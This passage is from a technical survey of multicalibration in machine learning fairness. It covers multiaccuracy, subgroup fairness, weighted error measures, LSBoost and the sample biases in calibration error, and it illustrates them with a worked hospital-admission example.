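### Multiaccuracy

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a weaker condition as a warm-up for their main algorithm. It requires predictions to be right on average in each group, without looking inside buckets. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, gave it that name and developed it as a method of its own. The multiaccuracy error of a group is the size of the sum of its bucket biases, added with their signs left in:

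Multiaccuracy error of g = |Σ_v B(v,g)|

For the members in the patient example, this is |0.020 − 0.010| = 0.010, compared with an ECE of 0.030, because overprediction in one bucket partly cancels underprediction in the other.

Errors can cancel completely in a group's average. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common types of people, each with a 50% chance of the outcome. The predictor assigns one type a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. If the whole population is the only group, the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate because its average is exactly right, but every prediction is off by 0.5. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar case to show that a predictor can be right on average and still discriminate by giving different predictions to people who are alike.

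Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve because the groups to check never change, whereas the cells in multicalibration change with the predictions. Roth shows that a single regression is enough. It adds a constant for each group to the original predictions, choosing the constants that minimize squared error. For the patients, the regression adds 0.0125 to everyone's prediction and then subtracts 0.0625 from members' predictions. This makes both group averages exact, but it reduces the squared error by only 0.000625, a tenth of the reduction from the four bucket-by-bucket corrections.

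The algorithm of Kim and colleagues falls between the two conditions. It takes an existing model, which may be a commercial service whose workings are hidden, and a small set of examples with known answers. It trains an auditor, a simple learning method such as a small decision tree, to predict the model's errors. If the auditor succeeds, the algorithm adjusts the model's predictions and repeats the process. The auditor also searches separately among people with predictions above 1/2 and people with predictions below it. In the patient example, this would separate the two buckets, and the auditor could find the members' error in each.

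Kim and colleagues tested the method on detecting gender from photographs, predicting income and a partly simulated medical diagnosis task. They were responding to a study of three commercial face recognition systems, whose accuracy at detecting gender differed by as much as 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Their corrections improved accuracy for minority groups even when the algorithm had no direct information about race or gender, as long as other features were correlated with them. In the photograph task, the auditor found errors more easily from a separately learned representation of the images than from the model's own, which had apparently lost some of the information needed to identify the model's mistakes.

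These results apply less to uncertain outcomes such as hospital admission. The analysis assumes that each input has one correct answer. If the family contains a function that closely matches those answers within a group, then predictions that are right on average against the whole family must also classify most individuals in that group correctly. There may be no function of patients' records that matches next year's admissions that closely.

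### Subgroup fairness

Working independently, Kearns and colleagues published their proposal in November 2017, the same month as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. They also wanted to protect a large family of overlapping groups, but they sought equal treatment instead of accurate prediction.

Kearns and colleagues begin with a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of Black people and half of white people. The classifier therefore passes separate tests for equal treatment by race and by gender, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result.

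Their condition, subgroup fairness, limits the following product for every group in the family:

(group's share of the population) × |acceptance rate in the group − overall acceptance rate|

For Black women, this is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Another version compares false positive rates and multiplies the gap by the share of the population that is in the group and does not have the outcome. Multiplying by the group's share allows larger gaps in smaller groups, as bucket bias does.

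Checking this condition is also equivalent to weak agnostic learning, and Kearns and colleagues show that it is intractable in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. Their training algorithm is a game in which an auditor looks for the most unfairly treated group and a learner responds with a new classifier, and it produces a random mixture of classifiers. They tested a faster variant on data about crime in American communities. It approximately equalized false positive rates over a very large family of groups, defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes, and still made useful predictions. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a later study found that standard fairness methods often satisfy their constraints for single attributes but violate them for combinations, so the gerrymandering problem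 does occur in practice.

Subgroup fairness and multicalibration can conflict. Suppose again that the hospital holds a bed for every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%. Under the original predictions, it holds beds for half of the members and half of the others, so the acceptance rates are equal. After the corrections, members have predictions of 0.40 and 0.30, so none of them gets a bed, while half of the others still do. The overall rate falls to 40%, and the product for members rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the corrections that made the predictions accurate also created a violation of subgroup fairness.

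The true probabilities always satisfy multicalibration but may violate subgroup fairness, so a more accurate predictor can lead to less equal decisions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered this a reason to strengthen calibration instead of requiring equal rates in more groups.

### What the guarantee offers

A multicalibrated predictor gives decision-makers better information about each group in the family. After the corrections, for example, the hospital would phone the 100 members in the lower bucket, whom it had wrongly passed over. The family need not define groups by sensitive attributes, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see as an advantage where the law forbids special treatment based on those attributes.

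Providing this information adds almost no squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing predictor has a multicalibrated counterpart with squared error at most 6α higher. Their method treats the old predictor's buckets as additional groups, so the new predictions must also be right on average wherever the old predictor gave a particular value. If the new predictions differ greatly from the old, they must be more accurate. In the patient example, squared error falls by 0.00625, which is exactly the average squared change in the predictions.

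The 6α allowance is generous. At α = 0.02, it would allow the squared error to rise by 0.12, more than half of the patients' original error. The proof that the algorithm stops is a better reason to expect little increase, since each correction lowers the error and only rounding or estimation mistakes can raise it.

### What it leaves out

The guarantee covers only groups in the chosen family, and those groups can be defined only by recorded data. If the lender records only where people live, a single prediction for everyone in a poor community can be perfectly multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may offer no meaningful protection in such cases.

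Even members of groups in the family may be unprotected, because the definition allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group. Dwork and colleagues point out that the errors may fall on a different group in each bucket. With α = 0.1, ten groups could each have a tenth of their members in a different bucket, where their predictions are badly wrong. Every group could pass the test, although no bucket would be reliable for all ten. Dwork and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable if the definition is to serve as a certificate of fairness. They propose a stricter version that requires most buckets to be accurate for all groups at once, and they note that earlier algorithms already achieved this implicitly.

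The guarantee also doesn't equalize error rates, which the impossibility results would generally prevent. In the patient example, the corrections make them less equal. Under the original predictions, the hospital failed to hold a bed for 43% of the members it later admitted, compared with 21% of the other patients it admitted. Under the corrected predictions, the rate rises to 100% for members and stays at 21% for the others. This happens because members' actual admission rates are below 50% in both buckets and the hospital applies one cutoff to accurate predictions. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what the beds are for and which cutoff is chosen.

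Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend unequal error rates with the example of a rain forecast made a year ahead for two cities. The forecast gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast could hardly have been better. But the mayor of the wetter city could complain that its two sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the sunny days in the other city. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see no discrimination in this, because nobody could have known a year earlier which days would be sunny.

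They make a similar argument about Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risks should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalize false positives, though it should look for differences in risk among those customers. They accept that other situations may call for deliberate correction. If past discrimination has reduced people's salaries, for example, an accurate prediction of whether they will repay a loan perpetuates that disadvantage.

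The guarantee applies to averages, not to individuals. The 100 members whose corrected prediction is 0.40 might each have a 40% chance of admission, or 40 of them might be certain to be admitted and the other 60 certain not to be. The prediction is multicalibrated for members in both cases.

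## From the worst bucket to averages over buckets, 2020–2023

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempted small numbers of people by setting aside a fraction α of each group in their definition and limiting their theorems to groups above a minimum size. Later papers instead weighted each error by the share of the population it affects, as bucket bias does. To combine the weighted errors from different buckets into one number, researchers between 2020 and 2023 used the largest error, the sum of the squares or the sum of the absolute values.

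Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation*, still followed the older approach. They mainly wanted to extend multicalibration from averages to variances. For averages, they required predictions to match outcomes for every combination of group and predicted value, with guarantees only for large groups. They described the correction algorithm as a game in which one player chooses a predictor and an auditor looks for a set of people whose average prediction differs from their average outcome. The auditor needs only one such set to win, and the first weighted measure also depends on a single worst case.

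### The largest bucket bias

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, considered a hospital that must make predictions one patient at a time early in a pandemic, while both the patients and the treatments are changing. They divided the range of predictions into a fixed number of equal intervals and set the same limit for every group and bucket:

|B(v,g)| ≤ α, for every bucket v and every group g

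Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, adopted the same condition and called it the field's convention. In the patient example, the members' bucket biases are +0.020 and −0.010. The larger in magnitude is 0.020, so the predictor passes at α = 0.02 and fails at α = 0.01.

A limit of α on bucket bias allows a conditional bias of up to α divided by the cell's share of the population. For a population of 1,000 and α = 0.01, the limits are:

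| People in the cell | Largest conditional bias that passes |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 10 or fewer | No limit |

The tolerance loosens gradually as cells get smaller, whereas under the original rule it changed abruptly. With α = 0.05 and ten buckets, that rule required a cell holding 0.51% of a group to meet the full tolerance but exempted a cell holding 0.49%.

Weighting also makes the errors easier to estimate, and small cells go from being the hardest to check to the easiest. The standard errors given earlier for the conditional bias, 0.05 with 100 members and 0.15 with 10, become 0.005 and 0.0015 for the bucket bias.

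The disadvantage is that any cell with at most a fraction α of the population passes, however wrong its predictions are. Suppose a group has 10 members among the 1,000 patients. If a predictor gave each of them a probability of 0 and the hospital admitted them all, the predictor would still pass at α = 0.01. The original definition protected most members of every group in the family because it exempted only a fraction of each group. The weighted limit in effect exempts a fraction of the population, which may include an entire group.

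Haghtalab and colleagues note that the two kinds of definition are equivalent if every group makes up at least a constant share of the population. But converting one into the other can require a much stricter limit on bias. With α = 0.05, ten buckets and groups of at least 20%, the smallest cell that the original algorithm had to check holds 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001 of the population. To keep the conditional bias below 0.05 in a cell of that size, the limit on bucket bias would have to be 0.00005, a thousand times smaller than α.

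Haghtalab and colleagues also give an algorithm that tightens the limit for small groups to α times the square root of the group's share of the population. At α = 0.01, the limit for the group of 10 patients falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If all 10 are in one bucket, their conditional bias is then at most 0.10.

Roth points out that the number of buckets must be fixed in advance, because otherwise the limit might not constrain a predictor that uses many different values and assigns each to only a few people.

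### Why the maximum suits large families of groups

Gupta and colleagues chose the maximum partly because it lets an algorithm handle a very large family of groups. With 1,000 groups and 10 buckets, the algorithm must control 10,000 bucket biases. Each could be too high or too low, so there are 20,000 conditions. The earlier method they adapted, designed for ordinary calibration, limits the average squared violation over all the conditions. Its error bound for this problem would grow with a power of the number of groups.

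They instead tracked a sum of exponentials, with one term for each condition. Because exponentials grow quickly, the largest violation dominates the sum, and the logarithm of the sum closely approximates the maximum. The bound then depends on the number of conditions only through its logarithm. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 10, and increasing the number of groups from 1,000 to a million raises it only to about 17.

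Haghtalab and colleagues turned this into a general method. They give every combination of group, bucket and direction of error a score, which averages 0.5 when the bucket bias is zero. For overprediction of members in the 0.6 bucket, the score averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.020 = 0.51. A learner tries to keep all the scores low while an adversary chooses which to emphasize. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that many existing multicalibration algorithms, which had looked unrelated, are versions of this game with different strategies for the two players.

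The maximum doesn't add up errors across buckets, and no choice of strategy can remove this weakness. For example, a second predictor could spread the same 1,000 patients evenly over ten buckets, with 20 members in each. Its predictions for members could be wrong by 0.50 in every bucket, too low in the bottom five and too high in the top five. Each bucket bias would then be 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010 in size, half the maximum for the original predictor. By this measure the second predictor is better, although its average calibration error per member is 0.50 and the original's is 0.15.

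### The weighted squared error

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, used a measure that adds up the errors from all buckets. They also replaced groups with functions h that can assign any number to an individual, not only 0 or 1. The weighted squared error of a predictor f with respect to h is

Σ_v Pr[f = v] · ( E[h(X)(Y − v) | f = v] )²

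Here Pr[f = v] is the bucket mass π_v. If h is a group g, the average inside the parentheses is −B(v,g)/π_v, where B(v,g) is the bucket bias, so the formula becomes Σ_v B(v,g)²/π_v.

In the patients' upper bucket, Y − v averages −0.20 for the 100 group members. Everyone else in the bucket counts as zero, so the average over all 500 patients is −0.04. Squaring this and multiplying by the bucket mass gives 0.5 × 0.0016 = 0.0008. The lower bucket adds 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002, for a total of 0.001. The total for the ten-bucket predictor is 0.010, so this measure correctly ranks it as worse.

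These values are on the scale of a squared probability, and doubling h quadruples them. A tolerance therefore means little without a limit on the size of h.

### Dividing by the bucket or by the group

In the calculation above, 400 patients who do not belong to the group dilute the members' error. An alternative is to average over members only and then weight by the number of members in the bucket. If μ(v,g) is the share of the population that is both in bucket v and in group g, this gives

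Σ_v B(v,g)²/μ(v,g) = Σ_v μ(v,g) · (conditional bias)²

For the members it is 0.1 × 0.20² + 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.005, five times the earlier figure, because members make up a fifth of each bucket. The correction algorithm removed this same amount of squared error when it fixed the members' predictions, lowering the total from 0.200 to 0.195.

Both versions appear in Roth's lecture notes. His definition for groups averages the squared conditional bias over the members, which gives 0.025 here, and requires the result to be at most α divided by the group's share of the population. Multiplying both sides by that share, 0.2, gives the equivalent requirement that 0.005 be at most α. In a later chapter, on general functions, he divides by the mass of the whole bucket, as Globus-Harris and colleagues do, which gives an error of 0.001 for the same members. For the same group and α = 0.002, the patient predictor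 therefore fails the definition for groups but passes the one for functions.

The choice matters most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, all its members are in a bucket that holds half the population, and their conditional bias is 0.30. Dividing by the group's mass gives an error of 0.0009. Dividing by the bucket's mass gives 0.000018, which is 50 times smaller.

Dividing by the bucket's mass can also hide which group has the larger errors. The patient predictor is calibrated overall, so members and others have bucket biases of equal size in each bucket, and both have a weighted squared error of 0.001. Dividing by the group's mass gives 0.005 for members and 0.00125 for others, a ratio of four to one, because the members' error is spread over a quarter as many people.

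That version has a clearer meaning for groups, but it does not carry over directly to functions, because a function that is positive for some people and negative for others has no members to count. The weighted L_p family of 2025 also divides by the mass of the whole bucket.

### The link to boosting

Boosting builds an accurate predictor by repeatedly running a learning method that does only slightly better than a trivial guess. The correction algorithm already resembled boosting, since each correction lowers the squared error. Globus-Harris and colleagues made the connection exact for classes of functions that are closed under scaling and shifting, meaning that if a class contains h, it also contains a·h + b for any numbers a and b. Linear functions and regression trees satisfy this. A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to such a class if and only if, in every bucket, no function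 in the class has a lower squared error than the constant prediction v.

One direction of the proof shows how to turn a calibration error into a better prediction. Let c be the average of h(X)(Y − v) in a bucket, and replace the prediction v with v + ηh(X), where η is a number to choose. The squared error in the bucket falls by

2ηc − η² · E[h(X)² | f = v]

The reduction is largest when η = c / E[h(X)² | f = v], where it equals c² / E[h(X)² | f = v]. In the patients' upper bucket, with h equal to 1 for members and 0 for others, c is −0.04 and the average of h² is 0.2. The best η is therefore −0.2, which moves members' predictions from 0.60 to 0.40, the same change that the first step of the correction algorithm made. The squared error falls by 0.0016/0.2 = 0.008 in the bucket and by half as much, 0.004, in the whole population.

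Conversely, suppose the predictor is calibrated over the whole population and some function h lowers the squared error in a bucket by at least α. Then the average of h(X)(Y − v) in that bucket is at least α/2, so the predictor is not multicalibrated with respect to h.

This equivalence leads to a simple algorithm, which Globus-Harris and colleagues call LSBoost:

1. Round the predictions to a grid.
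2. In each bucket, run a regression to find the function in the class with the lowest squared error for the people there.
3. Replace the bucket's predictions with the values of that function, and round again.
4. Repeat until a round brings too little improvement, and return the predictor from before that round.

In the patient example, suppose the class contains every function that gives one value to members and another to everyone else. In the upper bucket, the regression returns 0.40 for members and 0.65 for everyone else. In the lower bucket, it returns 0.30 and 0.175. One round lowers the squared error from 0.20 to 0.19375, a reduction that took the correction algorithm four steps.

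Let B be an upper limit on h². LSBoost uses a grid with 2B/α steps and stops when a round lowers the squared error by less than α/(2B). When it stops, the weighted squared error is at most α for every permitted h. Otherwise the regressions would have lowered the squared error by more than α/B, and rounding could have cancelled at most half of that. As with the correction algorithm, the falling squared error limits the number of rounds, here to 2B/α. At α = 0.01 and B = 1, that is 200 rounds, each with a regression in every bucket.

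The practical advantage of LSBoost is that it needs only ordinary regression on parts of the original data, whereas earlier methods had to relabel the examples or call a classification algorithm. The regression has an exact solution for linear functions, but usually depends on heuristics for regression trees and neural networks. Multicalibration is therefore still hard in the worst case, but the hard step is now a regression task that existing software handles well. *Multicalibration Boosting* later extended the approach by replacing Y − v with the derivative of other loss functions, including those used to predict quantiles.

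### When multicalibration makes a predictor optimal

Predictions can have a small weighted squared error and still be inaccurate. If the only function in the class is a constant, predicting 0.4 for all the patients gives a weighted squared error of zero. Globus-Harris and colleagues worked out exactly how rich a class must be for multicalibration to guarantee the lowest possible squared error, which only the true probabilities achieve.

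A class of functions satisfies the weak learning condition if, on every subset of the population where the true probabilities have a lower squared error than the best constant prediction, some function in the class also beats the best constant, by however small a margin. The class satisfies this condition if and only if every predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to it is optimal.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose a multicalibrated predictor is not optimal. Then in at least one bucket the true probabilities do better than the prediction v. Because the predictor is calibrated, v is the best constant for that bucket, so by the weak learning condition some function in the class also does better than v. The equivalence above then implies that the predictor is not multicalibrated, which contradicts the assumption.

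The earlier example of 50 women and 50 men among the members shows why the condition is necessary. All 100 have a corrected prediction of 0.40, but suppose the true probability is 0.6 for the women and 0.2 for the men. If the class contains only functions of membership, no function in it can improve on 0.40 for these people. The predictor is multicalibrated with respect to the class, but its squared error is at least 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 above the minimum.

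Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a constant prediction would be approximately multicalibrated even over a very large number of randomly chosen groups, because each random group has about the same average outcome as the whole population.

An approximate version of the result requires the class to beat the best constant by more than γ wherever the true probabilities do. With suitable settings, LSBoost then stops within 2/γ² rounds, and its squared error is at most 2γ above the minimum. At γ = 0.01, that is at most 20,000 rounds and an excess of at most 0.02, a tenth of the patient predictor's original squared error.

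These theorems explain when multicalibration leads to accuracy, but it is hard to certify a predictor's accuracy with them because their condition covers every subset of the population and refers to the true probabilities, which nobody observes. A weaker version compares the predictor with the best function in a chosen class instead of with the true probabilities. If the functions used for multicalibration satisfy the weak learning condition relative to that class, a multicalibrated predictor does at least as well as the best function in it.

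### ECE as the common yardstick

The third way to combine the buckets is to compute the ECE of each group. The multicalibration error is then the largest ECE of any group in the family, which is 0.030 for the patients and 0.100 for the ten-bucket predictor.

According to Roth, *Omnipredictors (2021)* used an algorithm that controls a closely related sum. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves many loss functions. The algorithm divides the population into parts, splits a part when it finds a function that reveals an error there, and merges parts when there are more than 2m of them. It ignores any part with less than α/(4m) of the population. There are at most 2m parts, so the ignored ones hold at most α/2 of the population in total and can add little to the sum.

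*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts the guarantees of six earlier algorithms into ECE to compare them. ECE is familiar, is on the scale of a probability, and can't be reduced by dividing people among more predictions. If a predictor splits one bucket into ten nearly identical values and spreads the members' error evenly among them, the largest bucket bias falls to a tenth, but the ECE stays essentially the same.

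Small groups still get little protection, because a group that makes up 1% of the population can never have an ECE above 0.01.

### Converting between the measures

Suppose that a predictor uses m buckets and no bucket bias is larger than α. (*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* writes λ for the number of buckets, a symbol that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used for their width.) The sum of the absolute bucket biases is then at most mα. But predictions within a bucket may differ, and ECE compares outcomes with each exact value. The solution is to move every prediction to the center of its bucket. This changes each one by at most 1/(2m), so it adds at most that much to the sum:

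ECE ≤ mα + 1/(2m)

With ten buckets and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Using more buckets reduces the second term but increases the first. To guarantee an ECE of 0.02, the best choice is 50 buckets with α = 0.0002, which makes each term 0.01. The limit on each bucket must then be a hundred times smaller than the ECE it guarantees. In general, an ECE of ε requires a limit of about ε²/2.

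No rounding is needed if everyone in a bucket already has the same prediction. For the patients, the bound is 2 × 0.020 = 0.040, and the actual ECE is 0.030. For the ten-bucket predictor, the bound is 10 × 0.010 = 0.100, which equals its ECE, so the factor m cannot be improved in general. Conversely, the worst bucket's error is never greater than the ECE, because the largest term in a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum.

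The conversion from weighted squared error uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that an average is never greater than the square root of the average square. Dividing each bucket bias by the bucket mass and then weighting by that mass gives

Σ_v |B(v,g)| = Σ_v π_v · |B(v,g)|/π_v ≤ √( Σ_v B(v,g)²/π_v )

For the patients, the ECE is the average of 0.04 and 0.02, each with weight 0.5, which is 0.030. The square root of the average of their squares is √0.001, or about 0.032. The two results are equal only when the ratio of bucket bias to bucket mass has the same absolute value in every bucket, as it does for the ten-bucket predictor. The weighted squared error of a group is never larger than its ECE, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it.

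| Predictor and group | Largest bucket bias | ECE | Weighted squared error, divided by bucket mass | Weighted squared error, divided by group mass in bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient example, members | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Patient example, others | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.00125 |
| Ten-bucket predictor, members | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The original definition also implies a bound on average error. At α = 0.05, predictions for the exempt 5% of a group may be wrong by as much as 1, and the other 95% have a calibration error of at most 0.05. The average calibration error per member is therefore at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or just under 2α. Groups smaller than the minimum share γ have no such guarantee, but their ECE cannot exceed γ.

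Such conversions give only upper limits, and they can make an algorithm designed for another measure look worse than it is. For example, a weighted squared error of 0.0004 implies an ECE of at most 0.02, but a predictor whose mistakes are concentrated in a few buckets may have an ECE of 0.02 with a larger weighted squared error.

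## How the choice of buckets changes the measured error, 2022–2026

When nearby predictions are pooled into buckets, changing the bucket width can move the measured error from 0 to about one half, even though the predictor stays the same. The measured error is too low when the buckets are wide and too high when they are narrow.

### Wide buckets and cancellation

Within a bucket, overprediction at one value offsets underprediction at another. The earlier ten-bucket predictor's predictions for members were 0.50 too low in the bottom five buckets and 0.50 too high in the top five, and the members' ECE was 0.100. If we merge the ten buckets into five pairs, the errors in the middle pair cancel and the ECE falls to 0.080. With a single bucket, the ECE is 0 because only the average prediction matters, and multicalibration becomes multiaccuracy.

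Merging buckets never raises the error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) therefore treats the bucketed error as a biased measure that understates the true calibration error even with unlimited data.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding the bucket width to the measured error. Replacing each prediction with the average outcome in its bucket produces a perfectly calibrated predictor, and the average change is at most the bucketed error plus the width. The sum is therefore an upper limit on how far the predictions are from the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, which the bucketed error alone is not. The paper also recommends shifting all the bucket boundaries by the same random amount, so that the result depends less on where they fall.

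### Narrow buckets and sudden jumps

Tiny shifts in the patients' predictions raised the ECE from 0 to 0.40 by putting each patient in a separate bucket, but the ECE can also jump when every bucket is large. Suppose that half of a population will have the outcome and half will not. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. A second predictor gives 0.499 to the people who will have the outcome and 0.501 to those who will not. Each half now has its own bucket, with a gap of 0.501 between prediction and outcome, so the ECE is 0.501 even though each prediction moved by only 0.001. Błasiok and colleagues use a version of this example to show that the ECE is discontinuous, meaning that arbitrarily small shifts in the predictions can make it jump.

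The measured error still jumps when the buckets have equal width. With 99 buckets, 0.5 is in the middle of a bucket that contains both predictions, and the error is 0, but with 100 buckets, 0.5 is a boundary and the error is 0.501. Błasiok and colleagues also cite two experimental studies in which changing the number of buckets changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

### Noise in small samples

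The examples so far assume that outcome rates are known exactly. Now suppose we test a perfect predictor on a random sample of 10,000 people, spread evenly over 100 buckets, and the true rate in every bucket is close to 0.5. With 100 people in each bucket, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.05, and its average distance from the true rate is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.04. The measured ECE is about 0.04, although the true error is 0.

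A group of 500 people split across the same buckets has only five members per bucket, and the average error per member appears to be 0.19.

| People in the sample | Buckets | People per bucket | Apparent error per person for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 0.04 |

Using five buckets for the small group would reduce its noise to that of the whole sample, but real errors could cancel out within such wide buckets.

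Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the cause of this bias "folding". An estimated gap may be positive or negative by chance, but taking absolute values makes the negative estimates positive, so they no longer cancel the others. Folding matters most when the true error is small compared with the noise. In one of their illustrations, a true error of 0.010 has an average estimate of 0.025, while on the same curve a true error of 0.045 has an average estimate of 0.047.

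The effect appears in data from a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients. A model for predicting death within 30 days was fitted to 8,830 of them and tested on the others. Its average error was 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand in a sample of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have shown an error of about 12.0 per thousand in the samples of 500. These errors were estimated with a smooth curve, so replacing buckets with a curve doesn't prevent folding.

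This bias can make a fair predictor look unfair. If one group is a tenth the size of another and the predictor is perfectly calibrated for both, the smaller group's apparent error is about three times as large. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that many calibration measures seemed to favor light-skinned people over dark-skinned people, but that the differences came from unequal sample sizes.

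Weighting by population share makes the group's ECE smaller but no more informative. The group of 500 is 5% of the 10,000-person sample, so weighting reduces its apparent ECE to about 0.009. A real average error of 0.19 per member would give the same weighted value.

### Correcting for the noise

One response is to estimate the bias and subtract it. The method in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats each bucket's observed outcome rate as the true rate. It then simulates new samples, measures how much the extra noise raises the error, and subtracts that increase. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster exact calculation.

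This correction is too small when the predictor is nearly perfect. In the sample of 10,000, the observed rates already contain noise. Adding the same amount of noise again multiplies the average gap by √2, from 0.040 to about 0.056. The method subtracts the increase of about 0.017, which leaves an error of 0.023 even though the true error is 0.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead look for the true error that would produce the observed one on average. Their best method shrinks all the estimated errors by a single factor until the expected measurement matches the observed one. In simulations with perfect models, it removed 66% of the bias from one common type of curve, compared with 43% for a version of the subtraction method. In the heart attack data, it lowered the estimate for samples of 500 from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, still above the 3.9 it gave for the largest sample. It sometimes overcorrected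 when the true error was large.

Squared errors are easier to correct because noise raises the average squared error by exactly its variance, which we can subtract. With 100 people in a bucket and a true rate of 0.5, that variance is 0.0025. No equally simple formula exists for absolute errors.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the subtraction method was less biased with buckets holding equal numbers of people than with buckets of equal width. Even a corrected estimate does not show whether a group's predictions are accurate or its sample is too small to tell. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) addresses this by reporting confidence intervals. It uses one sample to choose sets of people to check and a separate sample to test them, with intervals wide enough to account for testing many sets at once.

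### A running total instead of buckets

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids buckets by using the Kuiper statistic. The method sorts a group's members by prediction and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of members. The statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest points of this total. It equals the largest net error over any interval of predictions, so the data determine the interval.

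For the members in the patient example, with outcomes evenly mixed among equal predictions, the running total rises to 0.05 over the lower bucket and falls to −0.05 over the upper one. The statistic is 0.10, which is lower than the average calibration error of 0.15 per member because it counts only the worst interval, here the upper bucket. The statistic can also jump, as in the example with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, where it rises from 0 to 0.25.

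To compare groups, Guy and colleagues divide each group's statistic by the standard deviation that its final running total would have if the predictions were right. They then multiply by the corresponding standard deviation for the whole population and report the largest result. In the patient example, this scaling multiplies each group's statistic by the square root of its share of the population. Members score 0.10 × √0.2 = 0.045, and the others score 0.025 × √0.8 = 0.022.

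This is a compromise between errors per member and errors averaged over the population, and it keeps the noise about equal across groups of different sizes. Haghtalab and colleagues used the same square root in their tighter limit for small groups.

Guy and colleagues tested the weighting on a survey of 134,094 California households, with a model that predicted whether each had a tablet computer. After a standard recalibration, the statistic for the whole population fell from 0.057 to 0.004, and the weighted maximum over groups fell from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the weights, the maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53, because it came from very small groups. They conclude that the unweighted version is useless. But the weights can hide a serious error in a small group until the larger groups are well calibrated.

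### Low-degree and smooth multicalibration

The jumps at bucket boundaries occur because a bucket counts each prediction either fully or not at all. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, replace this with a weight w(v) that can change gradually with the prediction. In the notation used here, they require

|Σ_v w(v) · B(v,g)| ≤ α, for every group g and every permitted weight function w

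The choice of weight functions gives four conditions. The table shows the largest weighted sum for members, first with their original predictions and then after we subtract 0.05 from each prediction to correct the group average.

| Condition | Permitted weights | Original predictions | After subtracting 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 1 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Degree-2 multicalibration | 1 and v | 0.010 | 0.006 |
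| Smooth multicalibration | Any function between 0 and 1 that changes by no more than v does | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Full multicalibration | 1 in one bucket, 0 in all others | 0.020 | 0.015 |

Degree-k multicalibration uses the weights 1, v, v², …, v^(k−1). Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and each higher degree adds a test. Smooth multicalibration with tolerance α implies degree-k multicalibration with tolerance (k − 1)α for k ≥ 2. Full multicalibration implies smooth multicalibration only if the limit on each bucket is much stricter, as in the conversion to ECE.

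Degree-2 multicalibration already rules out a kind of overconfidence that multiaccuracy allows. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a multiaccurate predictor assigns probability 0 to one type of person and 1 to another, though both have a 50% chance of the outcome. Its bucket biases are −0.25 and +0.25, which cancel, but their sum weighted by the predictions is 0.25, so the predictor fails at degree 2.

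More generally, let f be the prediction and p* the true probability. If the degree-2 condition holds exactly, the average of f² in each group equals the average of f·p*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of f² is no greater than the average of p*². Since the averages of f and p* are also equal, the variance of the predictions within a group cannot exceed that of the true probabilities. With a tolerance of α, the bound on the average of f² loosens by 2α divided by the group's share of the population. At α = 0.01, the bound for a group that makes up 1% of the population loosens by 2, which makes it uninformative because f² is at most 1.

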